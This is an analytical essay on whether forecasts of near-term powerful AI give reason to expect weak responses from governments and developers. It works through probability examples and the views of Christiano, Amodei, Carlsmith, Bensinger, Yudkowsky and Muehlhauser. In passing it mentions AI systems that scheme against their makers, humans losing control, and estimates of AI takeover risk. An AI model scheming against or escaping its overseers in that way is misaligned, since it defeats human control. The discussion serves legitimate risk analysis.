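# Does Expecting Powerful AI Give Reason to Expect Weak Governance?

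## The question and the two beliefs it connects

Many people who expect highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) within a few years also expect governments and AI companies to handle it badly. Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, holds both views. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed development. He also said that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough" to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

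The forecast that powerful AI is coming concerns what engineers can build and when, while the belief that governance will be weak concerns how well people in government and companies do their jobs. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, yet the two often appear together, as if the forecast were a reason for the pessimism. It is a reason only if learning that powerful AI is coming makes a weak response more probable than it was before.

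In this report, a response is weak if it falls short of what the same institutions usually manage on serious threats. Someone who thinks governments handle every threat poorly is therefore not, on that ground alone, predicting a weak response to AI.

The pairing comes in milder and stronger forms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, complains of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and worries that early government action is at least a year behind the technology. But he also finds many policymakers more open to acting than before. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat of extinction, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They wrote in *The Problem* (2025) that the pace of AI had caught governments and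 voters unprepared. Their pessimism was about how institutions had done so far, since they thought a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe.

### Powerful AI, takeoff and institutional competence

Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, including AI research. Including AI research matters because systems that can improve AI might shorten the time everyone else has to adjust. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the phrase for a more capable model, one that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

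Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a "soft" takeoff of years or decades from a "hard" one of minutes to months. This report calls them "slow" and "fast". Takeoff speed is separate from arrival date. Powerful AI could arrive in 2027 and improve gradually, or arrive in 2045 and far surpass humans within weeks. Governments have time to prepare if AI arrives late, and time to react to what they see if takeoff is slow.

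Institutional competence is how well governments and developers notice a problem, decide what to do, coordinate, and carry out the decision. Amodei's essay on policy provides an example of each step from ordinary policy.

Noticing depends on someone collecting the right facts. If a statistics office does not record which jobs automation has displaced, ministers cannot tell that kind of job loss from an ordinary slump. Amodei therefore wants governments, which hold data that companies lack, to expand their economic statistics. Deciding means settling on a course with authority behind it, and here the familiar example is the US Congress, which can take several years to pass a law. (Amodei grants that there is often good reason for this, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.)

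Coordinating means getting separate bodies to act on one plan. California, New York and Illinois each passed a transparency law for AI developers while Anthropic was still urging a single federal standard. Carrying out a plan takes staff and procedures that can handle the workload. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe, and Amodei expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm that pipeline unless the agencies reform it. The problem there is the agencies' capacity, since nobody disputes their goal or authority.

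An institution can be good at one step and poor at another, so "governments are incompetent" is too broad a claim to test. Christiano's doubt is mainly about noticing and responding in time, and Amodei's is mainly about deciding. The steps apply to companies too. A developer's staff might notice dangerous behaviour in a model within hours but still fail to agree with rivals on what to do about it.

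### How soon forecasters expect it

Forecasts in late 2026 differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing AI panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Taken at face value, the 80% and 25% figures together imply about a one-in-five chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

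Patel expects it much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), an essay published November 13, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said at least the better part of a decade. Two weeks later he hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). There, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would feed on itself and cause an explosion in capability over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

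These people are not all forecasting the same thing, and they did not answer at the same time. The panel replied in spring, months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Patel says AI's rapid progress in mathematics, including that result, is one of the important reasons he changed his mind. One of the panel's near-term forecasts had almost come true by the time the survey ended. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. This is some reason to think the panel's median forecasts are too late. However, Patel's dates rely on an analogy between solving mathematical problems and doing AI research. Erdil thinks the evidence is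 too thin to be very confident that better AI researchers alone, with a fixed stock of computing power, would produce years of progress in months.

### What it takes for the forecast to support the pessimism

One claim is evidence for another when the other is more likely if the first is true than if it is false. Let A be "powerful AI is coming soon" and B be "the response will be weak". Then A supports B when

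P(B | A) > P(B | not A),

where the upright bar means "given". B has a meaning in both cases. If powerful AI is decades off, governments still have AI to deal with, including systems that help attackers break into computers, and they can do that well or badly.

Invented numbers can illustrate the test. Suppose a person thinks A is as likely as not, and puts the chance of a weak response at 60% if A is true and 40% if it is false. Overall, that person gives a weak response a 50% chance. Learning that A is true would raise this to 60%, so the forecast modestly supports the pessimism. A second person might put the chance of a weak response at 90% whether or not powerful AI is coming. This person is much more pessimistic, but the forecast contributes nothing to that. The pessimism must have another source, perhaps the thesis of civilizational inadequacy, which holds that society predictably leaves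 important, solvable problems unsolved because of how it arranges incentives and information.

Evidence also works in both directions, so if A makes B more likely, B makes A more likely. This can be misleading here. Weak government makes an early arrival of powerful AI more probable simply because a strong government might have prevented it. Someone who learned only that powerful AI had arrived in 2028 could infer that nobody had stopped it, but not why.

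Many of the shortest forecasts explicitly assume that nobody slows AI development, so they are not evidence that nobody will. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They admit that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming it while their published materials implied the opposite. Christiano's one-in-three estimate has the same condition, as does Kokotajlo's warning that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slows the companies.

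The question is therefore best put in terms of what is feasible. Suppose developers could build powerful AI within a few years if nothing held them back. Does that make governments and developers more likely to respond weakly?

### Why the same people may hold both beliefs

The simplest explanation is that the forecast supports the pessimism, through some mechanism such as lack of time. But the two beliefs can also go together because both rest on a third. Someone who believes that AI companies compete ferociously has reason to expect both that powerful AI will arrive soon and that developers will cut corners. Once that person has decided how fierce the competition is, a date for powerful AI adds little to the case for expecting carelessness.

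One argument for expecting weak governance works only if the evidence about AI was as obvious to officials as it was to the person making the argument. SammyDMartin described this argument in a comment on Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). If it was obvious to you in 2021 that AI would transform the world within decades, and governments then did nothing, you would conclude that governments are generally incapable. But if it was not obvious to officials, they did nothing because they had not yet understood, and they may act once they do.

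The remaining explanation is that the two beliefs are common in the same social circle. Another commenter there, JWS, suggested that the San Francisco Bay Area rationalist scene, which took up AI risk early, leans libertarian and so expects little of the state by default. JWS conceded that this was a broad stereotype. Libertarian instincts can just as easily lead people to expect excessive regulation, and Barnett is a partial counterexample to JWS's suggestion. He replied that he shared much of that background but still expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, though often without much thought.

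Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of correlated answers. Experts who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risk and can always switch off a misbehaving system. They wanted advanced AI sooner and knew less of the safety literature. Experts in the other cluster expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and gave safety research a high priority. Safety researchers' average agreement that AI that surpasses humans is too far away to worry about was 1.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 for academics.

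Field did not ask about the competence of governments, so the survey cannot show that pessimism about institutions belongs to either bundle. A correlation also cannot show which belief came first. Social circles may play a part, since the sample included about ten safety researchers and most came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. A better test would be to follow people whose forecasts change quickly, as Patel's did in 2026, and see whether their opinion of governments changes too.

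### The links between powerful AI and the response

If the forecast supports the pessimism, it must be because powerful AI changes something about the response. The most direct candidate is speed. In a takeoff of months, a legislature that needs years to pass a law will finish too late, however able its members. Secrecy makes problems harder to notice, because developers can use a new model inside the company before anyone outside knows what it can do. Race pressure, the incentive to drop caution because a rival may otherwise get ahead, makes coordination harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

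Other links weaken the case for pessimism. More capable AI may make its dangers harder to ignore, and visible danger moves voters and officials in a way that abstract warnings do not. Governments have sometimes directed money, people and legal powers towards one urgent goal far faster than usual. Capable AI could also do some of the work of government, such as drafting rules or inspecting systems. Forecasters may also underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster, a tendency the philosopher Stefan Schubert named sleepwalk bias.

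Amodei accepts the forecast without treating a bad outcome as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

The links that make strong governance more likely and those that make it less likely affect different steps of the response, so they need not cancel out. An alarming incident could persuade every member of a legislature within a week that AI is dangerous, and the legislature could still need two years to write the law.

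## Competence and adequacy: what the forecast does and does not imply

The forecast alone establishes none of these links. Suppose everyone became certain that developers could build powerful AI within three years if nothing held them back. People could work out a good deal about which jobs computers will be able to do, but not how many inspectors a regulator will hire, whether two rival governments will trust each other enough to sign a treaty, or whether a company's board will overrule its chief executive. Conclusions about institutions also require a premise about institutions, such as "legislatures cannot keep up with anything that changes every few months." That premise may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the record of legislatures.

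The two beliefs still seem connected, partly because "they will handle it badly" is ambiguous. It can mean either that governments and developers will do worse than they usually do, which is a claim about competence, or that they will do about as well as usual but their response will not be good enough for the problem, which is a claim about adequacy.

If a town council keeps a four-metre sea wall in good repair, an eight-metre surge will still flood the town, but the council will be no worse at maintaining walls than before. Powerful AI may similarly increase what institutions need to do without making them less capable.

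### The same institutions facing a harder problem

Suppose, for illustration, that any response could be scored on an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, and that every score in that range is equally likely beforehand. If the problem needs a score of at least 4, the response has a 40% chance of failing. If the problem needs at least an 8, the chance is 80%. The average score is 5 and the highest possible score is 10 in both cases, so raising the requirement from 4 to 8 doubles the chance of failure without changing how competent we should expect the response to be.

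Worse institutions could produce the same 80% chance of failure. If the problem stays at 4 but responses fall anywhere from 0 to 5, four-fifths of that range is too low. A forecaster who says "80%" could mean either case, and the remedies differ. If the institutions are poor, raising them to an ordinary standard would halve the risk. If the problem needs an 8, the institutions already meet that standard, so they would have to exceed it or someone would have to make the problem easier, for instance by slowing AI down.

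The difference also affects how much to learn from past failures. Suppose an observer thinks a set of institutions is equally likely to be ordinary (scoring from 0 to 10) or poor (scoring from 0 to 5). If the institutions fail at a problem that needed a 4, the observer should think it two-thirds likely that they are poor, because poor institutions fail such a problem twice as often as ordinary ones. If they fail at a problem that needed an 8, the probability rises only from 50% to about 56%, because ordinary institutions usually fail that one too.

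The example makes the large assumption that people respond no better to a hard problem than to an easy one. If a problem four points harder drew a response four points better, scores would run from 4 to 14 and the chance of failure would stay at 40%. If the response improved by only two points, the chance would be 60%. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree largely about how far people raise their effort as a problem gets harder.

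### Carlsmith's two profiles

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) draws a similar distinction for the alignment problem, roughly the problem of developing AI far more capable than people without losing control of it. His "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard this is, such as which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme against their makers, and how much performance a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. Nobody yet knows these facts or can choose them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure, and it depends much more on what people do.

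Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of avoiding failure. In "victory", people keep control and gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits, perhaps because they never build such AI.

The overall chance of failure is then a sum over every problem that civilization might face:

P(failure) = Σ P(problem) × P(failure | problem).

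The problem profile gives the probability of facing each problem, and competence is reflected in the chance of failing at it. Suppose someone puts 75% on a problem that needs a 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, with a 40% chance of failure, and 25% on one that needs an 8, with an 80% chance. They should expect failure with probability 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 50%. If learning that powerful AI is coming soon reverses the weights, the chance of failure rises to 70%. The whole increase comes from the weights, because the estimate of how institutions would do on each problem hasn't changed.

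Carlsmith also breaks competence into parts, which helps show where the forecast might affect it. In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell where the frontier and the range are, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the frontier is about to leave the range. Carlsmith compares the three to what someone needs to explore a dark cave with toxic slime on the walls: a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the self-control to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

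Of the four steps, risk evaluation mostly involves noticing, while restraint requires deciding, coordinating and carrying out. Safety progress depends largely on research, so a government could be excellent at all four and still not have the science it needs.

Suppose safety research extends the range by one step a year and a developer's capability grows at the same rate. The developer then needs no restraint. If AI begins to speed up AI research, so that capability could grow by three steps a year, the developer has to forgo two of every three steps to stay safe. The safety researchers are as productive and the managers as careful as before, but that level of care is no longer enough. If there are several developers, one careless company can undo the restraint of the others.

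Carlsmith concedes that a single scale of hardness leaves something out. A civilization that relies heavily on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, might do well on one problem profile and badly on another that is no harder overall. The border between the problem and the civilization's competence is also less sharp than the formula suggests. Whether AI research can speed itself up is a technical fact, but companies and their governments decide how fast to let that happen.

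A civilization that could not survive the worst conceivable problem is inadequate to that problem, but that alone does not make it incompetent. Carlsmith describes a case in which a sudden breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence that can easily take over the world. No civilization would survive this, so calling one incompetent for failing would make the word useless. Preparing for that case, he argues, could lead planners to centralized and highly coercive global government, which has many drawbacks of its own. He would aim at improvements that help in many cases, though he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the actual problem is extremely hard.

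### What the case for doom assumes about society

This distinction came up in a 2023 public argument about how much the case for AI doom (human extinction or something comparable) depends on a low opinion of society. The argument began in April, when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed his grounds for alarm in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Bensinger used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the whole range of science and engineering.

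Nine of the ten reasons concern AI and software. Bensinger expected such systems to outstrip human scientists almost as soon as they existed, and thought nobody knew how to make them pursue the goals their makers intended. The eighth reason concerns society. He wrote that, as of April 2023, neither the machine-learning field nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously, and that most of those who took it somewhat seriously would not worry about anything until experiments had proved it dangerous. He attributed this mostly to the subject's strangeness, saying that researchers who changed their minds tended to keep quiet for fear of sounding like cranks, so the news spread slowly. He also cited the thesis of civilizational inadequacy as background, and said people could still change all this.

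Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, thought this got the balance of the argument wrong. He wrote on Twitter that MIRI's argument seemed to him "almost more about sociology than computer science", and that it seemed to assume that people would react too late, would not give up rewards to reduce a risk, and would not coordinate, and that government was feckless. He thought this was a big part of why people found the argument overconfident, since few believe anyone can predict society that well.

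Schubert objected that nine of the ten reasons were about the nature of AI and only one, which Bensinger discussed in less detail, was about how society would respond. He argued that someone issuing a warning is trying to provoke a response, so it makes sense for them to focus on the technology, but someone making an all-things-considered prediction has to predict the response too. He thought the list gave good reasons to take the risk seriously but was less good as a list of reasons to expect ruin.

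Bensinger collected and answered both criticisms in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He argued that nobody can call a response inadequate without some view of what would be adequate. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will not care how few people work on it, and someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary will not mind that governments have not imposed one, so he had to argue about AI first. He also denied having a detailed or especially gloomy theory of society. He was not pessimistic about society in most areas, but thought AGI was an unusually hard problem.

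The claims he did need about society were weak, meaning that they assume little and are easy to accept. One was that humanity does not consistently scale up its effort in proportion to how important, difficult and strange a problem is. In the example above, this means that a problem four points harder will not reliably get a response four points better. But the claim leaves open whether the response would improve by one point, which makes the chance of failure 70%, or by three, which makes it 50%.

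To show how little he was assuming, Bensinger quoted a conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky said he was making no specific predictions about what governments would do. He was only sceptical when other people imagined elaborately good reactions, as if from a nicer political universe that had handled Covid-19 differently. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky must at least rule out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disaster. Yudkowsky agreed, because such cooperation sounded to him like something that had never happened.

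Moskovitz was not convinced that Bensinger had cleanly separated AI from society. Bensinger counted "deployment", the problem of what to do once dangerous AI is possible and other groups can build it too, among the technical difficulties. Moskovitz regarded race dynamics, regulation, pressure on company leaders and the hiring of watchdogs as part of the social response. Bensinger granted that the deployment problem mixes technical and social claims, and that even the difficulty of alignment depends partly on what other people would do. But he thought the social claims were again weak, such as the claim that if fifty random large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

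This example depends on how many companies have the means and how likely each is to use it. If each of fifty companies independently had a 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 40%. With only three companies at 5% each, it would be about 14%. The claim that at least one would use it is therefore modest only for someone who already grants that fifty companies will have the means. Bensinger expected better hardware and software to spread by default. That is largely a technical forecast, but "by default" means in the absence of a response, and licensing, export controls and security at the companies would all affect how many have the means. Moskovitz was right that judgements about institutions enter the argument earlier than Bensinger's list suggests.

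### Does an uncertain response make the outcome uncertain?

Schubert replied with an argument that he thought many people would make. On this argument, whether AI brings doom depends on how society responds. Because that response is uncertain, doom is also uncertain, and its probability cannot be very high.

The last step does not follow, as the scale from 0 to 10 shows. Someone who knows nothing about how well society will respond might treat every score as equally likely. If the problem needs a 9.9, the chance of failure is still 99%. Uncertainty about the response makes the outcome uncertain only when some of the plausible responses would be good enough and a fair number would not. If nearly all of them would fall short, failure is likely even though the response is uncertain.

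This is essentially the answer that Bensinger gave. He accepted that there was a tension, and said that uncertainty about society's response was one of his largest reasons for hope. But he argued that if a problem demands enough of civilization, we can be fairly confident that civilization will fail, even if we don't know how it will fail. He thought this problem demanded a great deal because people would have to solve both alignment and deployment, get many things right in each, and do some of them in ways that nobody had tried before.

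The reasoning is valid if the demand is as large as he says. His confidence therefore rests on a judgement of how hard the problem is, which is a judgement about AI, as he maintained. But any doubt about the difficulty is then also a doubt about the conclusion. Someone who is 60% sure that the problem needs a 9.9, and otherwise thinks it needs a 4, should put the chance of failure at about 75%, which is alarming but far below 99%.

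Aryeh Englander, a researcher on AI risk, asked Yudkowsky in a conversation reproduced in Bensinger's list how he could be so sure of his overall view of the problem when other thoughtful people had views that implied much less risk. Yudkowsky answered that one cannot "milk" uncertainty for a chance of success, just as someone who does not understand rockets should not conclude that a rocket has a fair chance of landing on target. He added that many optimists would appear in every world, including the doomed ones, so their presence proves nothing.

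The point about the chorus is a good reason not to rely on how many people hold a view, but it is not a reason to give no weight to the optimists' arguments, which Englander had asked about. The rocket comparison also assumes part of what is in dispute, because some optimists deny that building AI safely is like hitting a distant target. Bensinger is more careful here than Yudkowsky. He notes that NASA launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once, so a long list of requirements does not by itself rule out success.

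How much is demanded of governments also depends on the plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the US government race to build superintelligence and align it along the way. In a comment under *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Bensinger objected that this was like asking a bureaucracy to open a thirty-digit combination lock in a handful of years. He proposed instead that governments coordinate on a ban, which he called "not a particularly weird ask" because governments ban things, and copy one another's bans, in far less dangerous areas all the time.

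The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 Bensinger said that a panicked ban might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or 20 with great luck, and that he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, because the same problems would remain. A ban would therefore be a modest first demand, followed by a much harder one. Still, the 2024 comment weakens the argument from size. If an international prohibition is the sort of thing governments do, its size alone does not justify confidence that they won't do it. One would have to argue that they cannot maintain it for long enough. In Carlsmith's terms, a ban that held would count as costly non-failure, which may require less of a civilization than victory.

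The argument resumed in 2025 after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. The philosopher William MacAskill criticized the book, and Bensinger answered in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a response beneath the reply, MacAskill suggested that the risk of AI takeover was between 1% and 40%, and favoured many partial measures, including ways to slow an explosion in AI capability. If MIRI's claim was that present work was insufficient, he asked how anyone could be so confident of that, even allowing for help from AI and extra time.

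Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained MacAskill's lower estimate in a way that separates competence from adequacy. As Shlegeris read him, MacAskill did not think that AI companies or humanity were handling the danger thoughtfully, but he was more hopeful about what would happen even if they were not very thoughtful or competent. Bensinger holds nearly the opposite view. He does not especially fault society's competence, but he expects disaster because the problem is so hard. Whether someone expects things to go well or badly is therefore a poor guide to what that person thinks of institutions.

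### How the forecast could matter indirectly

Bensinger named timelines as a major reason for his pessimism, and wrote that he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. So for him the forecast supports pessimism about the outcome, because it means less time to solve a hard problem. It could also support pessimism about the response itself if less time made institutions perform below their usual standard, which would be most likely in a fast takeoff.

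The following numbers are invented to show the structure of such a link. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance if powerful AI is coming soon and a 10% chance if it is not. (The second figure is low partly because it covers the possibility that powerful AI never arrives.) Suppose also that a weak response has an 80% chance if takeoff is fast and a 50% chance otherwise. If powerful AI is coming soon, the chance of a weak response is

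0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62%,

and if it is not, the chance is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%.

The forecast therefore supports the pessimism by raising the chance of a weak response by nine percentage points. It raises the chance of a fast takeoff by 30 points, a fast takeoff raises the chance of a weak response by 30 points, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In any chain of this kind, the effect shrinks at each step. Someone can therefore think that the forecast matters a great deal for takeoff speed, and that takeoff speed matters a great deal for governance, yet find only a modest link between the forecast and governance.

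Now suppose that in a slower takeoff the danger becomes visible and prompts people to act, so that the 50% falls to 40% if powerful AI is coming soon. The 62% then becomes 56%, and the forecast adds only three percentage points.

| Case | Chance of fast takeoff | Weak response if takeoff is fast | Weak response otherwise | Weak response overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is not coming soon | 10% | 80% | 50% | 53% |
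| Powerful AI is coming soon | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Powerful AI is coming soon and its danger is visible in a slower takeoff | 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% |

The link is easy to reverse. If visible danger cut the 50% to 35%, the forecast would not change how good a response we should expect, and below 35% it would be a reason to expect a better one. The link also reverses if visible danger helps by ten points in a fast takeoff as well as in a slower one, because the total is then 52%, just under the 53% for a world without powerful AI soon.

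Getting real numbers would require different kinds of evidence for different columns. Research on AI can inform the chance of a fast takeoff, but the chance of a weak response in each case has to be estimated from how institutions have behaved under pressure. A better response may also still be inadequate. Bensinger compares slow and fast takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one. If he is right about how hard the problem is, the difference between 62% and 56% would hardly change the outcome, but on MacAskill's view it could matter a good deal.

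## Civilizational inadequacy: the general case for pessimism

In the invented example above, the response to AI had a 50% chance of being weak even without a fast takeoff. Estimating a real figure requires a view of how institutions usually behave. One such view is civilizational inadequacy, the thesis that society predictably leaves solvable problems unsolved. Yudkowsky set it out in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is mostly about medicine, science and central banking.

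Yudkowsky starts with stock pricing, which society does well. Ordinary investors cannot expect to predict next month's Microsoft share price better than the market does, because thousands of skilled people look for pricing errors and can make millions by correcting one. He then asks what else works like this. He calls a part of society adequate at, say, saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price, and inadequate if a well-known opportunity of that kind goes unused.

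Adequacy here depends on whether easy opportunities remain unused, whereas in the previous section it depended on how hard the problem was. What Yudkowsky calls inadequacy is closer to low competence, because it means failing at problems that people have the means to solve. A society that solved every such problem could still fail at one that required a competence level of 8.

In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he writes that systems usually end up "dumber than the people in them" because of layers of bad incentives, and he treats competent systems as rare. He does not assume that any particular system will fail. He wrote that competence at Japan's central bank would not surprise him, and that incompetence would not surprise him much either. He attributes the failures to incentives rather than to stupid individuals. In the book's dialogues, a character who blames fools and villains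 argues with an economist who explains the same failures by the incentives of fairly ordinary people.

### How solvable problems stay unsolved

Sometimes decision-makers gain nothing from the better outcome. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Its governors received no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else had the authority to change the policy. An investor who spotted the mistake could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. Similarly, scientists earn less fame for settling a question with a large study than for raising it with a small one, so they run a lot of small studies.

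In other cases, people who know about a problem cannot get others to believe them. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one might offer only $8,000 for a good car worth $10,000, and the honest seller cannot prove its value. Yudkowsky applies this to infants who need intravenous feeding. He blames the soybean oil in the standard American formula for devastating liver damage. In a trial he cites of infants who already had such damage, four of the 42 who received fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide a correct formula. A doctor who knew this could warn people, but many others also give warnings, some of them mistaken or dishonest, and a stranger cannot easily tell which ones deserve attention.

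Finally, a whole system can settle into a bad state that no one can escape by acting alone. Such a state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing course while everyone else stays put. Yudkowsky's simplest example is the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Suppose each trader values Craigslist at one point for each other person who uses it, and a better rival site at two. If all 100 other traders use Craigslist, a trader who moves alone drops from 100 points to zero. Moving is worthwhile only after 34 of the others have moved, when the new site is worth 68 points and the old one 66. Everyone would be better off if they all moved, but no one wants to be among the first 34.

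He thinks academic publishing works the same way. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look there, and the committees look there because that is where the best work appears. This has let a few publishers charge high prices for papers that volunteers review and edit. Occasionally a journal's entire editorial board has resigned to start a new journal, but such moves are hard to organize.

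Faults like these are hardest to fix when they occur together. If researchers chase citations while funders care only about doing good, one altruistic researcher can take up a valuable but unfashionable project and get it funded. If the funders chase prestige instead, the altruistic researcher can't get funding, and an altruistic funder who joins the system can't find a researcher to do the work. This is why Yudkowsky expects a few good people to fix some failures and make no difference to others.

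The book describes a stuck system in politics. Politicians avoid a subject because journalists would treat any mention of it as a blunder, and journalists treat it as a blunder because no serious politician mentions it. Such a silence can end abruptly. Yudkowsky believes this happened with gay marriage, and with the dangers of AI in 2014, when Elon Musk's offhand remark about "summoning the demon" made the subject respectable after a careful essay by Stephen Hawking had not. He offers no study to support this. But if he is right, a stuck system can change quickly after a long delay, so being stuck today is weak evidence that it will still be stuck in five years.

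### Muehlhauser on organ donation and nuclear weapons

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had already applied a looser form of the idea to AI in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). He describes a meeting of influential people where someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices. For example, if one country gets far more organ donors by enrolling everyone who does not opt out, others should do the same. The group found the proposal boring because it was obviously right, but they also agreed that it was impossible and moved on.

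Muehlhauser concluded that a civilization that cannot get organ donation right should not be handling self-improving AI, which looked much harder than things people routinely fail at. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because institutions put more effort into some problems than others. Organ donation is a minor issue for most voters, and a government that neglects it might still work hard on a frightening issue. His own advice allowed for this, since he thought people should start earlier and spend more on AI. He compared civilization to a 5-foot-3 basketball player, who has to work harder at basketball than at other goals.

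He wrote that his pessimism "doesn't follow from any conceptual argument or any simple extrapolation of current trends". It came from combining many impressions of how the world works, much as someone might judge whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first. He did not try to defend it in the essay, and thought settling the question would take at least a book. This makes the view hard to check, since two people with different impressions can disagree without either having made an identifiable mistake.

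In a footnote, Muehlhauser also asked whether competence rises with capability. Someone in 1950 might have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for fifty years, yet it did, "if only barely". Perhaps nuclear weapons forced governments to become more careful. If powerful AI did the same, expecting it would be a reason to expect better governance.

The nuclear record supports this only weakly, because the world may have avoided nuclear war largely by luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 69 years from 1945 to 2014, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. At an annual risk of 5%, that chance would have been only about 3%, so the record is strong evidence against a 5% risk but very weak evidence against a 1% risk. Muehlhauser's other hopeful case was CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.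 He granted that if civilization would handle AI as well as it had handled CFCs, there might be more urgent things to work on.

### The claim about governments in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to AI policy in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they answer that it depends on how and how soon governments get involved. They report meeting policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. They add that, according to an adviser they know, Congress as of June 2025 generally did not believe the companies' claims to be building superintelligence.

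This is mainly a failure of information. Even if each group is competent at its own job, the problem could go unsolved because each thinks the other is responsible for it. The diagnosis is fairly hopeful, because a mistaken belief about who is in charge is easier to correct than a conflict of interest. The evidence comes from the authors' own conversations, and people who visit Washington to warn about AI probably meet an unusual selection of officials.

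Yudkowsky and Soares also single out Google's chief executive, who had said that the underlying risk was "pretty high" but that the higher it got, the likelier humanity was to rally. They see this as another case of someone on the technical side leaving the solution to others, but they do not refute his prediction in that passage. In August 2025 they judged that governments had not yet mustered anything close to a serious response. By 2026, however, Amodei was finding many policymakers more open to acting.

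### When the decision-makers' own lives are at stake

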